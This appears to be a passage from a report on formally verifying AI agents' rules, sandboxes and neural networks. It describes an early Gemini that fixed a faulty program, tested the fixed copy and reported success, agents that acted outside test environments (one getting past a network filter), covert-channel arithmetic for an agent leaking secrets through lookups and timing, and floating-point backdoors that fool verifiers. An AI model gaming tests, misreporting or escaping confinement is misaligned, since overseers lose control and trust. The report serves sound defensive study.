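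The newest models probably do better than 83%. Zhang and colleagues had two AI systems review the 54 translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 that the judge had rejected. The reviewers classed only 4 as real errors and attributed most of the rest to mistakes by the judge. But this review misses about one error in six, and Opus 5.5 was one of the reviewers. Nobody reviewed the translations that the judge accepted, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training.

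A fixed judge raises more false alarms, relative to real ones, as translators improve. Let e be the share of compiling translations that are unfaithful, f the share of faithful ones that the judge rejects, and m the share of unfaithful ones that it accepts. The share of rejections that are real errors is then

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f).

If f and m are both 10%, real errors make up 79% of rejections for a translator that is wrong 30% of the time, but only 8% for one that is wrong 1% of the time. With the second translator, staff who had to check every rejected rule would mostly find correct ones, and might stop checking carefully.

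### Translating the rule back

A judge who has just read "spend at most 100 in total" expects the formal rule to limit the total and may not notice that it doesn't. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the work between two models. The first receives only the formal rule and describes it in English, and the second compares this description with the original requirement. For the wrong budget rule, the first model would write "each payment is at most 100", and the second would only have to compare two English sentences.

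The method was tested on 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements in four languages. In about a third of the pairs, the formal statement had been rewritten without changing its meaning, so a judge could not score well merely by noticing edits. The verifier accepted the program in all 182 Dafny pairs that had a planted mismatch.

On the Dafny pairs, the two-model method caught 94.5% of the mismatches and accepted 91.7% of the faithful contracts, an average of 93.1%. A single model shown both texts averaged 84.0%, or 88.9% when its prompt listed harmless rewrites and common errors. When the first model could see the requirement, the share of mismatches caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points across the four languages. This supports the idea that knowing the intended answer biases the reading.

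The method may matter less as judges improve, since the strongest judge in the study scored about as well with a single prompt that included the list. In that comparison, though, the two-model version also showed the judge the formal text, which had slightly weakened the main results. The tests used short statements with artificially introduced defects, many of which were plain negations in the Isabelle and Rocq pairs, so a payment policy with pages of definitions would be a harder test.

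Specifications for programs have similar problems. In a 2025 benchmark of verified code generation, the developers read their own specifications and found about a tenth too weak and a further sixth poorly translated, according to Amster and colleagues. A model can therefore succeed on such a benchmark by proving a program correct against the wrong specification. Amster and colleagues also describe a 2026 system that translates a legal statute into logic, back into English and into logic again, then uses an SMT solver to check whether the two formal versions agree. This catches inconsistent translations, but a misreading in the first step can go undetected if the later translations preserve it.

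Policies are harder to translate than theorems because they are often vague. "Buy at a reasonable price" has no exact meaning to preserve, and LeanGuard's formal rules leave out parts of its written policies. A comment on the LessWrong forum post *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* notes that gaps arise before any translation, because what people want can differ from what they say they want and from what they would want if they knew better.

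### Testing a specification

The simplest way to test a rule is to try it on a case with a known answer, which Goldweber and colleagues do with small proofs. Suppose the company expects its rule to reject payments of 60 and 50 together, and uses Dafny to try to prove this. For the rule "each payment is at most 100" the proof fails. Dafny can instead prove that the rule admits the two payments, which confirms the fault. Such a test helps only if somebody thinks of the case, so a company that has forgotten about subscriptions will not test for them.

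Goldweber and colleagues used these small proofs on QBFT, a protocol that lets computers agree on the next block of a blockchain even if some of them are hostile. Its specification describes what an attacker can do. It wrongly prevented the attacker from reusing signatures copied from certain messages. It also restricted the attacker too little in two ways, one of which let the attacker send blocks with honest computers' signatures that it had never received. The mistakes hid one another, so the safety proof succeeded as written, but it failed once Goldweber and colleagues let the attacker reuse the copied signatures.

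IronSpec also automates part of the search through mutation testing. Suppose the purchasing agent's guard correctly limits the total, but the specification says only that each payment a is at most 100. IronSpec makes one small change to the specification at a time, such as swapping one variable for another. If it replaces a with s′, the total after the payment, the result is

s′ ≤ 100.

This specification is stricter, and Dafny can still prove that the guard satisfies it. The original therefore allows behaviour that the guard never shows. IronSpec reports the change, and a person decides whether the company meant to allow that behaviour. To keep the list of reported changes short, IronSpec discards those that make the specification weaker, equivalent to the original or vacuous.

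IronSpec's methods found ten specification faults in six real verified systems, with at least one in each system. Mutation testing found two, the small proofs found three, and an automatic check for outputs that the specification doesn't constrain or inputs that it ignores found five. The specification for Amazon's encryption library was so weak that an "encryption" that returned a single zero byte for every message would have satisfied it, although the library's actual code appeared to be correct. Of the 61 changes that IronSpec reported in all its tests, 13 were false alarms.

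Mutation testing misses mistakes that the program and the specification share. If the guard also limits only single payments, Dafny cannot prove that it meets the stricter version of the specification, so IronSpec discards that version without a warning.

Developers can also damage the system while leaving the specification alone. If they delete the guard's test that a ≥ 0, Dafny can still prove that the recorded total never exceeds 100, which shows that the specification does not exclude negative payments. Cordy, Lazreg and colleagues tried this on two case studies in *Towards Strengthening Formal Specifications with Mutation Model Checking*, and the specifications detected only 40% and 60% of the randomly damaged models.

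A vacuity check looks for rules that hold only because their conditions are never met. If a rule applies only when a < 0 and a > 100, a solver can immediately report that no number satisfies both. Goldweber and colleagues mention a verified smart contract in which Notional Finance found a double-spending vulnerability in 2022. Part of the specification was vacuous, and manual inspection had missed it. A condition can also be logically possible but never arise in the system, as with PocketFlow's empty list of tool calls, so a good check has to examine the system as well as the formula.

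Ordinary testing may be more useful than one would expect from these proof-based methods. In property-based testing, a program generates many test cases and checks whether a property holds for each. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of PBT for Validating Formal Specifications*, a 2026 post by Feng and Sergey, reports that this method helped to find that 10% of the specifications in leading benchmarks for verified code generation were too weak. Sergey (2026) adds that it is surprisingly better than symbolic methods at finding problems in Lean specifications written by language models.

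### Writing the rule before the code

A specification written after the code may copy the code's mistakes, which is why Moon and Varshney hid the code from their model. Pant likewise recommends that people settle and validate the specification before an AI system writes any code or proof. Writing the specification independently of the code also makes mutation testing more useful, because the two are less likely to contain the same mistake.

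Models can undermine this separation by changing the program instead. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* describes an early version of Gemini that was asked to write a test for a deliberately faulty sorting program. Gemini corrected the program while copying it, ran the test on the corrected copy and reported success.

Writing the rule first does not help with cases nobody thought of. If the company never thinks of recurring charges, the specification will omit them whenever it is written. Pant also expects builders to keep revising the specification as requirements develop, and by then the code exists and can influence the revisions.

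### Is a specification easier to review than code?

The hope behind much of this work is that people will review a short specification instead of a long program. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects that nobody will need to look at AI-generated code once it comes with a proof, just as programmers do not read the machine code a compiler produces. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, proposes that the verifier check the answer and a human check the question. Lean-zip is a good example for this view, with a one-line central theorem and a 32,000-line proof.

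*Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* objects that a short, readable specification is "not necessarily a reasonable ask", however intelligent the model. A poor definition can make a theorem trivial. For instance, a proof that a translation from Python to Lean preserves a program's behaviour might assume that the program always finishes, which could make the proof nearly useless. A specification may also need to describe the compiler, the processor or the temperature inside a nuclear reactor. Each detail makes the statement longer, until reviewing it may be as hard as reviewing the code. Developers can leave such details open and prove that the program works whatever the temperature does, but often the property they want holds only within certain limits.

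One commenter on the post defends provers as much closer to withstanding manipulation than any other system. This person writes the main theorem statements with as little AI help as possible, so that any mistakes in them are their own and hopefully random, not planted by a model. Another commenter suggests writing software in Lean from the start, so that nobody has to translate it. Someone who replied doubts that this will catch on, because they expect most people who program with AI to stay with Python and TypeScript.

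The sides disagree less than the post's title suggests. The post comes from people who also work on verified AI-generated code and who see better ways to draw out and validate specifications as the main route forward.

Goldweber and colleagues' results show that even a short specification needs tests as well as inspection. The part of the QBFT specification that describes the attacker's moves has 48 lines, compared with about 15,000 lines of proof and implementation, and its developers still missed the faults. Kim (2026) adds in a conference keynote that AI systems now generate specifications as well, so the human reviewer may no longer be checking something a colleague wrote and can explain.

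How much easier the review is depends on the property. *The Specification Spectrum* argues that proving an AI-generated system completely correct first requires a flawless and comprehensive specification, which is daunting to write for most software. The purchasing company needs a much smaller one. It can read "total payments never exceed 100" in seconds, and then has to check what counts as a payment and where the total comes from. Those checks take work, but far less than reading the whole agent framework. If the company instead wanted a proof that the agent buys only what the office needs, the specification would have to describe the office, its stock and its plans, and reviewing that could easily take longer than reviewing the purchases.

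## What the sandbox guarantees

Even with the right rule and a verified guard, the purchasing agent stays within its limit of 100 only if the sandbox blocks every other route to the bank and the guard's records. The company may also want the sandbox to keep secrets in, so that an agent that has read the plan for a second office cannot pass it on, but this is much harder.

### Lampson's confinement problem

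In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data. Ordinary access controls can keep the program away from files it doesn't need, but it has to see some data to do its work, and it may pass that data to the program's owner. Such a leak usually leaves the customer with no evidence, unlike a wrong answer.

The note sorts the possible leaks into three kinds of channel, which the table applies to the purchasing agent.

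| Channel | Lampson's example | For the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | A temporary file that the owner can open | A note in a shared folder |
| Legitimate | The bill, of which the owner gets a copy | The order that the shop receives |
| Covert (never meant to carry information) | The service's effect on the speed of the computer | The time between two orders |

Total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program, would prevent leaks but is impractical. Even opening a file requires a call to the operating system, which can leak information. If the system blocks writes to a file while another program is reading it, the confined program can send its owner a bit by keeping the file open or closing it, and the owner can read the bit by trying to write to the file.

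Lampson therefore allowed a confined program to call programs that are themselves confined or that the customer trusts. The operating system must be trusted and must block every channel, although he doubted that anyone could rigorously list all the channels in even a moderately complex system. For legitimate and covert channels he proposed "masking", where the customer determines what goes into them. For example, the customer can work out the bill from a published price list. If masking takes too many resources, the customer can settle for limiting how much information a channel carries.

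Masking is awkward for AI agents because the order is a legitimate channel, and the company uses an agent so that it doesn't have to decide every order itself.

### Noninterference

To prove that a system doesn't leak, researchers need an exact definition of a leak. Let h be the secret, ℓ everything else that goes into a run, and O(h, ℓ) everything that an outside observer sees. A system satisfies noninterference if

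O(h₁, ℓ) = O(h₂, ℓ) for all h₁, h₂ and ℓ.

In words, changing the secret never changes what the observer sees.

A guard that sees an agent order 20 desks cannot tell whether the order reveals the plan for a second office, because it doesn't see what the agent would have ordered without the plan. A tester can run the agent with and without the plan and compare the orders, but that comparison covers only one pair of secrets.

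Language models usually generate text partly at random, so two runs may differ by chance and not because of the secret. For such systems, the definition requires every possible observation to be equally likely under h₁ and h₂.

A proof has to cover all pairs of runs, and it usually uses induction. The prover shows that the starting states are indistinguishable to the observer whatever the secret is, and that whenever two indistinguishable states take a step, the observer sees the same thing and the new states are also indistinguishable. It follows that no run of any length reveals the secret.

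Full noninterference is often too strict, because the company has to tell the shop how many desks it wants. Let D(h) be the part of the secret that the company agrees to release. The weaker requirement is

if D(h₁) = D(h₂), then O(h₁, ℓ) = O(h₂, ℓ).

If D(h) is the number of desks, a plan for 20 desks in Leeds and a plan for 20 desks in Berlin must lead to the same orders. Somebody has to choose D carefully, because if D(h) is the whole secret, every deterministic system meets the requirement, including one that publishes the plan.

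### The layers under an agent

An agent's software usually runs on top of several layers of isolation:

1. Process restrictions limit which files a program can see and which requests it can make to the operating system.
2. A container, such as one made with Docker, combines these restrictions with a separate view of the file system. Containers on the same machine share one operating-system kernel.
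3. A virtual machine has its own kernel. Software called a hypervisor divides the real machine among several virtual machines.
4. The host's kernel runs with full privileges and controls memory, devices and processor time.
5. The hardware enforces the memory boundaries that the kernel or hypervisor sets.

Developers test and audit these layers but seldom prove anything about them. Moon and Varshney make this point about common production sandboxes and mention Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that let programs gain privileges they should not have and went undetected for nearly a decade. A flaw in a shared kernel is especially serious because it can undo the restrictions on every container that uses the kernel.

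Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, estimates that mainstream operating systems contain thousands of bugs. These systems have tens of millions of lines of code, and a rule of thumb gives one to three bugs per thousand lines. The estimate allows for the possibility that code has improved since researchers derived that rule.

He also explains why nobody has verified Linux. Verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. A kernel like Linux is typically about a thousand times larger than a microkernel, which leaves as much as it can to ordinary programs. If the specification grew in proportion, the proof would take a million times as much work. Splitting the system into k parts and verifying them separately would, at best, divide the work by k. Most projects have therefore moved isolation into a small component and verified that component.

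### The seL4 microkernel

seL4 has roughly 10,000 lines of code and leaves device drivers, file systems and networking to programs outside the kernel. Programs get access through capabilities, tokens that identify one object and state what the holder may do with it. The company could give the purchasing agent's program a capability to send messages to the guard, but none for the network card. The agent could then reach the bank only through the guard, which is the complete mediation that proofs about guards assume.

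According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, the C code behaves exactly as its specification says, and in some configurations the same holds for the compiled binary. Three security theorems build on this result:

- Integrity means that a program cannot change data without authorisation.
- Availability means that it cannot interfere with other programs' access to resources. For memory, seL4 achieves this by making each program supply, from its own share, the memory that the kernel needs to serve it.
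- Confidentiality means that a program cannot learn other programs' information without authorisation. The theorem applies between "domains", groups of programs that take turns on the processor, and not between any two programs. The company would have to put the agent and the secret in different domains.

The original correctness proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines to cover 8,500 lines of C, about 24 lines of proof per line of code. Heiser puts the total today at well over a million lines. In more than 15 years of testing and use, nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code, but the developers have found small defects in every class of unverified code around it.

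The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes recent faults in the seL4 kernel. One let a program with enough authority crash the whole system, and another let one program overwrite a register value that belonged to another. Both affected verified configurations, because they were in code for managing caches and switching between programs, which the proofs assume is correct. A worse flaw, which let a virtual machine's software run its own code with the kernel's full privileges, existed only in unverified configurations. For version 17.0.0, the developers then audited the code that the proofs don't cover, and the Foundation thanks Anthropic in *seL4 News* for reporting a number of the issues.

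None of these faults contradicts a theorem, but a crash harms a company just as much when the fault lies outside the proofs. The record is strong evidence that the proofs work where they apply. It also suggests that a capable attacker would look for faults in the parts they don't cover.

In 2026, engineers completed seL4's confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors and proved functional correctness for its real-time version on RISC-V, another processor design. But the proofs still cover only a single processor core, while ordinary servers have many. They also leave out startup and the hardware unit that controls which memory a device can reach. They assume that devices with direct access to memory, such as many network cards, are absent or behave correctly.

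Most agent software expects an ordinary operating system, so the company would probably run Linux in a virtual machine on top of seL4. Bugs in Linux would then not endanger programs outside the virtual machine, but anything stored inside it, such as a password file, would be as exposed as before.

The security theorems also depend on the system's configuration. For example, integrity fails if two components that should be isolated can write to each other. For some configurations, a verified program sets the permissions exactly as a written description specifies, but that description can be wrong.

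In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents had acted outside their test environments. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic blamed misconfigured evaluations. Press Trust of India reported that one of OpenAI's agents had got past a network filter. A verified kernel does not protect against misconfiguration, because it enforces whatever permissions it is given.

### WebAssembly sandboxes

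WebAssembly, or Wasm, is a portable program format that provides a sandbox inside an ordinary process. It is useful for agents that write small programs, since compilers can translate many languages into it. Each Wasm program gets its own block of memory, and the compiler inserts checks to keep the program inside. If the block has N bytes and the program wants to read k bytes starting at address i, the condition is

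i + k ≤ N.

If a compiler computed this sum in too few bits, it would repeat the overflow error of the eight-bit spending guard and let the program read outside its block. Wasm's guarantees are therefore only as strong as the software that enforces them, as Bosamiya, Lim and Parno (2022) point out in *Provably-Safe Multilingual Software Sandboxing using WebAssembly*.

"Provably-Safe Multilingual Software Sandboxing using WebAssembly" presents two compilers that keep WebAssembly (Wasm) programs inside a sandbox. vWasm has a machine-checked proof, written in the language F*, that the compiled code stays inside its sandbox. rWasm translates Wasm into safe Rust and relies on the Rust compiler to prevent stray memory accesses. The compiled programs run fast, but the safety argument for rWasm is informal and depends on the Rust compiler being correct.

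A program that can only access its own memory is of little use to the purchasing company. To open a file or contact a shop, it has to call the runtime, the software that connects it to the rest of the computer. Johnson, Laufer and colleagues note in *WaVe* that the checks in compiled code can be verified, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted. Those proofs apply only to code inside the sandbox, so *WaVe* presents a runtime that is also verified.

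Such proofs don't cover the operating system, the processor, or the developer's choice of which functions to make available to the program. For example, if the runtime offers a function that contacts a bank, the program can spend money without leaving its block of memory.

### Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine

Cloud providers run different customers' virtual machines on the same hardware, and a flaw in the hypervisor could let one customer read another's data. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) announced a small Rust program that sits beneath AWS's Nitro hypervisor and that AWS designed for verification from the start. The hypervisor still manages the virtual machines, but it can access their memory only through the engine, much as an agent can access its tools only through a guard. AWS has since made the engine available on all its instances with Graviton5 processors.

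The Isabelle models and proofs grew from about 260,000 lines in December 2025 to about 330,000 when Becker, Chong and colleagues presented the work at a 2026 conference. By the integrity theorem, operations on one virtual machine leave the private state of another unchanged. The confidentiality theorem is a form of noninterference with permitted releases, like the requirement with D(h), and its proof shows that indistinguishable states remain indistinguishable.

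Becker and colleagues describe a narrower result than Mulligan's announcement, which claimed functional correctness for "all operations". Their proofs cover the core requests for managing virtual machines, power management, some utility functions, and part of the handling of failed memory accesses. They do not yet cover the management of PCI devices, such as network cards, or the virtual interrupt controller, which signals a virtual machine when a device needs attention.

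The proofs for AWS's Nitro hypervisor cover only one component, and so far only part of it, so Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* overstates the result when it calls Nitro the first formally verified cloud hypervisor. The proofs also assume that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct, whereas seL4's binary proof removes the need to trust the compiler. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and the proofs, which would help them judge whether the specification matches what customers expect.

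Even a complete proof would cover only the boundaries between virtual machines, not what an agent sends over a network connection that its machine is allowed to use.

### Leaks through permitted actions

The purchasing agent could be allowed to look up prices at eight shops whose websites all belong to one firm. The guard would permit every lookup because looking costs nothing. If the shops are numbered in binary from 000 to 111, the agent could send the bits 101 by looking up a price at shop 5, and the firm could read the bits from its records.

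Each choice among eight actions carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A thousand lookups carry 3,000 bits, or 375 bytes, which is enough for about sixty words of English. An encryption key of 256 bits takes only 86 lookups. No rule about single lookups is broken at any point, and the agent spends nothing. In general, n choices among k actions can carry up to

n · log₂ k bits.

The agent could do this without a plan of its own, by following instructions on a hostile web page. An honest agent can also leak information by accident, for example by looking up the price of 20 desks soon after it reads about the second office.

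The company can apply masking here by having ordinary software always check all eight shops in the same order. The agent then has no choice of shop to make, so that choice carries log₂ 1 = 0 bits. This requires seven extra lookups each time, and if the agent decides when to start a round, the timing remains a smaller channel. Limiting the number of choices adds less overhead. Twenty lookups can carry at most 60 bits, which is too little for the encryption key but more than enough for a yes-or-no answer about the second office.

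A single free-text message of 375 ordinary characters can carry as much information as the thousand lookups, and much of it can look like polite conversation. A company that lets an agent both read secrets and write to strangers therefore cannot expect any sandbox to ensure noninterference.

### Timing channels

The count of 3 bits per lookup ignores when each request arrives. If the agent can wait one, two, three or four seconds, and the firm can tell these delays apart, each lookup carries another 2 bits. The thousand lookups then carry 625 bytes in total.

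Whether a proof of noninterference rules out leaking a secret through the timing of requests depends on O, which defines what an observer can see. If O lists only the requests, two runs that differ only in their delays count as the same observation, so the proof does not rule out the leak. If O also includes the times, the proof has to show that the secret does not affect them.

Software between the agent and the network could send one request every minute and fill unused slots with dummy requests. The timing of requests would then reveal nothing, but the agent would work slowly. According to lecture notes from Purdue University, Steven Lipner considered a more general remedy in 1975, in which each program would see only a virtual clock that depends on its own activity. He was unsure whether this was possible, since users can tell the time without the computer, and he concluded that closing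 covert channels would make systems unreasonably slow.

Programs that share a processor have another channel, even if neither uses the network. They share caches, small fast memories that hold recently used data. One program can push the other's data out of a cache, and the other notices because its next access takes longer. Such signals are noisy, but noise doesn't close a channel. If the receiver misreads each one-bit signal with probability p, the channel can still carry

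1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per signal. For p = 0.1 this is about 0.53. Even at p = 0.45, when the receiver does hardly better than guessing, a thousand signals carry about 7 bits.

Spectre attacks do not need the victim's cooperation. Modern processors predict what a program will do next and start on it early. When the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in the caches, and an attacker can use them to recover secrets. *Citadel* (2023) describes these attacks as bypassing almost all hardware and software isolation.

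seL4's confidentiality theorem covers the kernel's storage channels but not timing. Heiser (2020), in *seL4 State of the Union*, said that the verification gives the best possible guarantee of isolation in space and "says nothing about temporal isolation". The reason is that the proofs describe the processor by its instruction set, which specifies what each instruction does but not how long it takes.

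His group proposes a countermeasure called time protection. The kernel divides some caches between domains, clears the rest whenever it switches domains, and makes every switch take the same time. Work to extend the verification to timing channels was still in progress in March 2026.

Other researchers start with the hardware. They have produced machine-checked proofs that, on certain processor designs, programs sharing a machine behave as if each had its own, even in their timing. These proofs are hard to extend to the processors in cloud servers, which are much more complex. For now, a company with a secret important enough to justify the effort can run the agent on a separate computer. This removes the shared caches, but the agent's network requests still need to go out at fixed times.

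## Proofs about the neural network itself

Guards, frameworks and sandboxes restrict an agent from outside and treat its language model as a black box. But a trained network is also a mathematical function whose owner knows every weight, so a proof can in principle be about the network itself. Such a proof covers a set of inputs D and a set of acceptable outputs P:

for all x ∈ D, f(x) ∈ P.

The most common claim is local robustness, which means that for a particular photograph that the network labels correctly, changing each pixel by at most ε never changes the label. To prove this, a verifier subtracts the score of each other label from the score of the correct one and tries to show that no difference is negative for any allowed change.

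The purchasing company could use a small network to classify invoices as genuine or fraudulent. A robustness proof might establish that slightly changing the amount on a particular fraudulent invoice never makes the network classify it as genuine. The proof would cover only inputs close to that invoice.

### A network with two units

Many networks consist of weighted sums and a simple function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Consider the network

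y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1.

Interval arithmetic calculates a range for each unit and then combines them. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so the combined bound is y ≤ 2. This bound is correct but loose, because the first unit reaches 1 only at x = 1 and the second only at x = −1.

Splitting the problem at x = 0 gives a better bound. If x ≥ 0, the second unit is 0 and y = x ≤ 1. If x ≤ 0, the first unit is 0 and y = −x ≤ 1. The two cases cover every input, so y ≤ 1.

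A verifier can also reach this bound without splitting if it keeps track of x. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(x) never rises above the straight line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1). The same holds in mirror image for ReLU(−x), so

ReLU(x) ≤ (1 + x)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2.

When the verifier adds the two bounds, x cancels and y ≤ 1 remains. This method, called linear bound propagation, works through a network layer by layer.

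The verifier can bound ReLU(x) from below by αx, for any slope α between 0 and 1. When the goal is to prove that x − ReLU(x) is never positive, α = 0 gives only an upper bound of 1, while α = 1 gives the required bound of 0. In large networks, even the best slopes usually leave a gap between the computed bound and the true one, and the verifier then has to split the problem into cases.

### Why the cases multiply

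A unit is undecided if the bounds allow its input to be either positive or negative. Each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so k of them can produce up to 2ᵏ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. The actual number is often far smaller because fixing the sign of one unit's input can also fix the signs of others. In the example, the sign of x settles both undecided units, so there are two cases instead of four.

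No known method avoids the explosion for every network. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) credits Guy Katz and colleagues with proving in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete, like many other problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.

A small construction makes the reason visible. Take a logical formula made of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and ask whether any choice of true and false satisfies all of them. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The unit

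ReLU(r − p − q)

equals 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. To exclude values between 0 and 1, add the term p − ReLU(2p − 1) for each variable p, which is zero only at p = 0 and p = 1. Now let a network add up all these terms. Its output is zero exactly when the inputs satisfy the formula, so a verifier that could always decide whether the output stays positive could also solve every such logic puzzle.

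### From Reluplex to branch and bound

*Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) extended an SMT solver to handle ReLU units and could verify networks about ten times larger than earlier tools. Its solver temporarily allows a unit's input and output to violate the ReLU function, then fixes the violations one by one. It splits a unit into two cases only when these fixes don't work, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) notes that many problems need few splits.

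The test case was ACAS Xu, a prototype system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each of its 45 networks has 300 units. The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

Most of the improvement comes from combining linear bounds with branching. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, reports that α,β-CROWN won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2025. α,β-CROWN first computes linear bounds for the whole network on a graphics processor and adjusts their slopes to tighten the bounds. If the bounds don't prove the claim, it splits the problem into two branches by the sign of one unit's input, adds that sign as a constraint, and computes the bounds again for each branch. It can drop a branch as soon as the bounds prove the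 claim there, so it rarely has to visit all 2ᵏ cases.

### The 2026 competition

α,β-CROWN won again in 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved the claim in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. The main track had 24 sets of problems, up from 16 the year before, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on six of the 24.

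| Network | Weights | Claim | Time per problem | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice obeys safety rules | 116 s | 100% |
| safeNLP sentence classifiers | 4,000 | All points in a box get the same label | 20 s | 100% |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | Pixel changes don't alter the label | 20 min on average | 100% |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | Pixel changes don't alter the label | 100 s | 88.5% |
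| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Pixel changes don't alter the label | 100 s | 80% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Changes of up to 1/255 per pixel don't alter the label | 100 s | 61.5% |

The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. VGGNet16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its 18 problems allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves few units undecided. The vision transformers are tiny and were the hardest of the six. (The benchmark's designers had removed the easiest transformer problems, so 61.5% understates how often the tool succeeds on ordinary images.)

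Networks trained to be easier to verify tend to classify less accurately. One such network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, labels 57% of the test images correctly. α,β-CROWN could prove for 35% of the test images that the label stays correct under any change of up to 8/255 per pixel.

The tools also make mistakes. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, so a tool could still gain points on average by guessing if it was wrong less than once in 16 tries. Eight of the 13 tools received penalties for wrong answers or missing counterexamples, including one for α,β-CROWN on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Another tool, ACT, reported proving all 200 vision-transformer claims, far more than the winner. Nobody refuted this, but the designers had removed images with easily found counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly answered "proved"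 every time could have scored just as well. ACT received ten penalties on other benchmarks.

Vibecheck came second. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and it solved 3,108 problems without a penalty. These results are good evidence that it works, but they are only test results.

### How far this is from a language model

The vision transformers in the table have at most 76,000 weights, while an open language model such as Llama-3.3-70B has 70 billion, almost a million times as many. Even VGGNet16 is about 500 times smaller than Llama-3.3-70B. Besides their size, current language models are hard to verify because they are transformers, which multiply computed quantities by one another and pass them through exponentials. Straight lines approximate these operations less well than they approximate a ReLU. The vision transformers in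 the table have only two or three layers, and their designers had already replaced one of the standard operations with a simpler one.

The set of inputs is also harder to describe for text than for images. A small change to every pixel leaves a picture looking the same, but removing a word such as "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. The safeNLP benchmark handles this by converting a sentence and its paraphrases into points and drawing a box around them. The proof covers every point in the box, but not a paraphrase that lies outside it. It also covers only the small classifier that processes the points, not the language model that produces them.

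Checking every possible input is not a feasible alternative. The older language model GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 4 × 10³⁷ prompts of eight tokens, and the purchasing agent reads whole web pages, which are much longer. The agent also generates its reply one token at a time, usually with some randomness, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. A claim about a whole reply therefore involves many runs of the network.

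*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to certify that GPT-2's next token stays the same under small changes to the numbers that represent the prompt. At a radius of 0.002, it certified this for 40% of 50 samples. The method multiplies an estimated error by a safety factor, which the researchers chose by experiment. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54% but also certified some false claims. With a factor of 2, it certified no false claims in 450 tests. The result is a useful measurement, but a factor chosen by experiment does not give the certainty of a proof.

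### The network that actually runs

Verifiers usually prove claims about a network that calculates with exact real numbers. Deployed networks use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and round the rest. In single precision, a common format,

(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0,

because the format cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1 and rounds it to 2²⁴. In double precision the answer is 1. Order matters too. In double precision, adding 1 to 2⁵³ and then subtracting 2⁵³ can give 0, while subtracting first gives 1.

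An attacker can use this to hide a backdoor. Let t be the sum above, let s(x) be the score for the correct label, and suppose the attacker changes the output to

s(x) − 1000(1 − t).

In exact arithmetic, t = 1, so the network behaves normally and a verifier can prove it robust. On a machine that calculates in single precision, t = 0 and the score falls by 1,000 for every input. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the precision or the order of operations in this way, and misled every verifier they tested.

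Running the verifier with exact arithmetic does not help, because the deployed network still rounds. Matching the network's precision would expose this trick, but graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next. Ten numbers can be added in more than 34 million ways, and a proof about the deployed network would have to cover every way the hardware might use. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point arithmetic, which has a bounded rounding error, as a more promising basis for such proofs.

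Rounding also causes problems without an attacker. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) describes inputs on which two verifiers' claims were false. Competition organisers used to accept counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by a small margin, so one tool could prove a claim, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026 the input has to meet the conditions exactly. A tool still gets points for a counterexample whose output meets them only to within 0.0001, but the organisers do not use that counterexample to penalise a tool that proved the claim.

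Converting a network from one software format to another can also introduce errors. *TorchLean* (2026) warns that a certificate for the wrong padding or attention mask "is still a certificate, but not for the intended computation". TorchLean defines a network once in Lean and uses that definition both to run the network and to check claims about it. However, the proof does not cover the fast routines for graphics processors, so they belong to the trusted base.

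### Certificates for the verifiers

A network verifier is a large program built for speed, and *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes proving it correct directly as close to infeasible. Instead, the verifier can produce a certificate that a simpler program checks, as with SMT solvers.

For the two-unit network, the certificate would record the split at x = 0 and, for each half, a short contradiction from the assumption that y > 1. Where x ≥ 0, the network gives y = x, and the input range gives x ≤ 1, so y would be both above 1 and at most 1. The other half works the same way. The checker confirms both contradictions and that the two halves cover all inputs.

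*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that the time needed to check one case grows only in proportion to the size of the constraints and the numbers. The checker can use exact fractions to avoid rounding errors. But a certificate needs an entry for every case the verifier could not avoid, so it can become very large.

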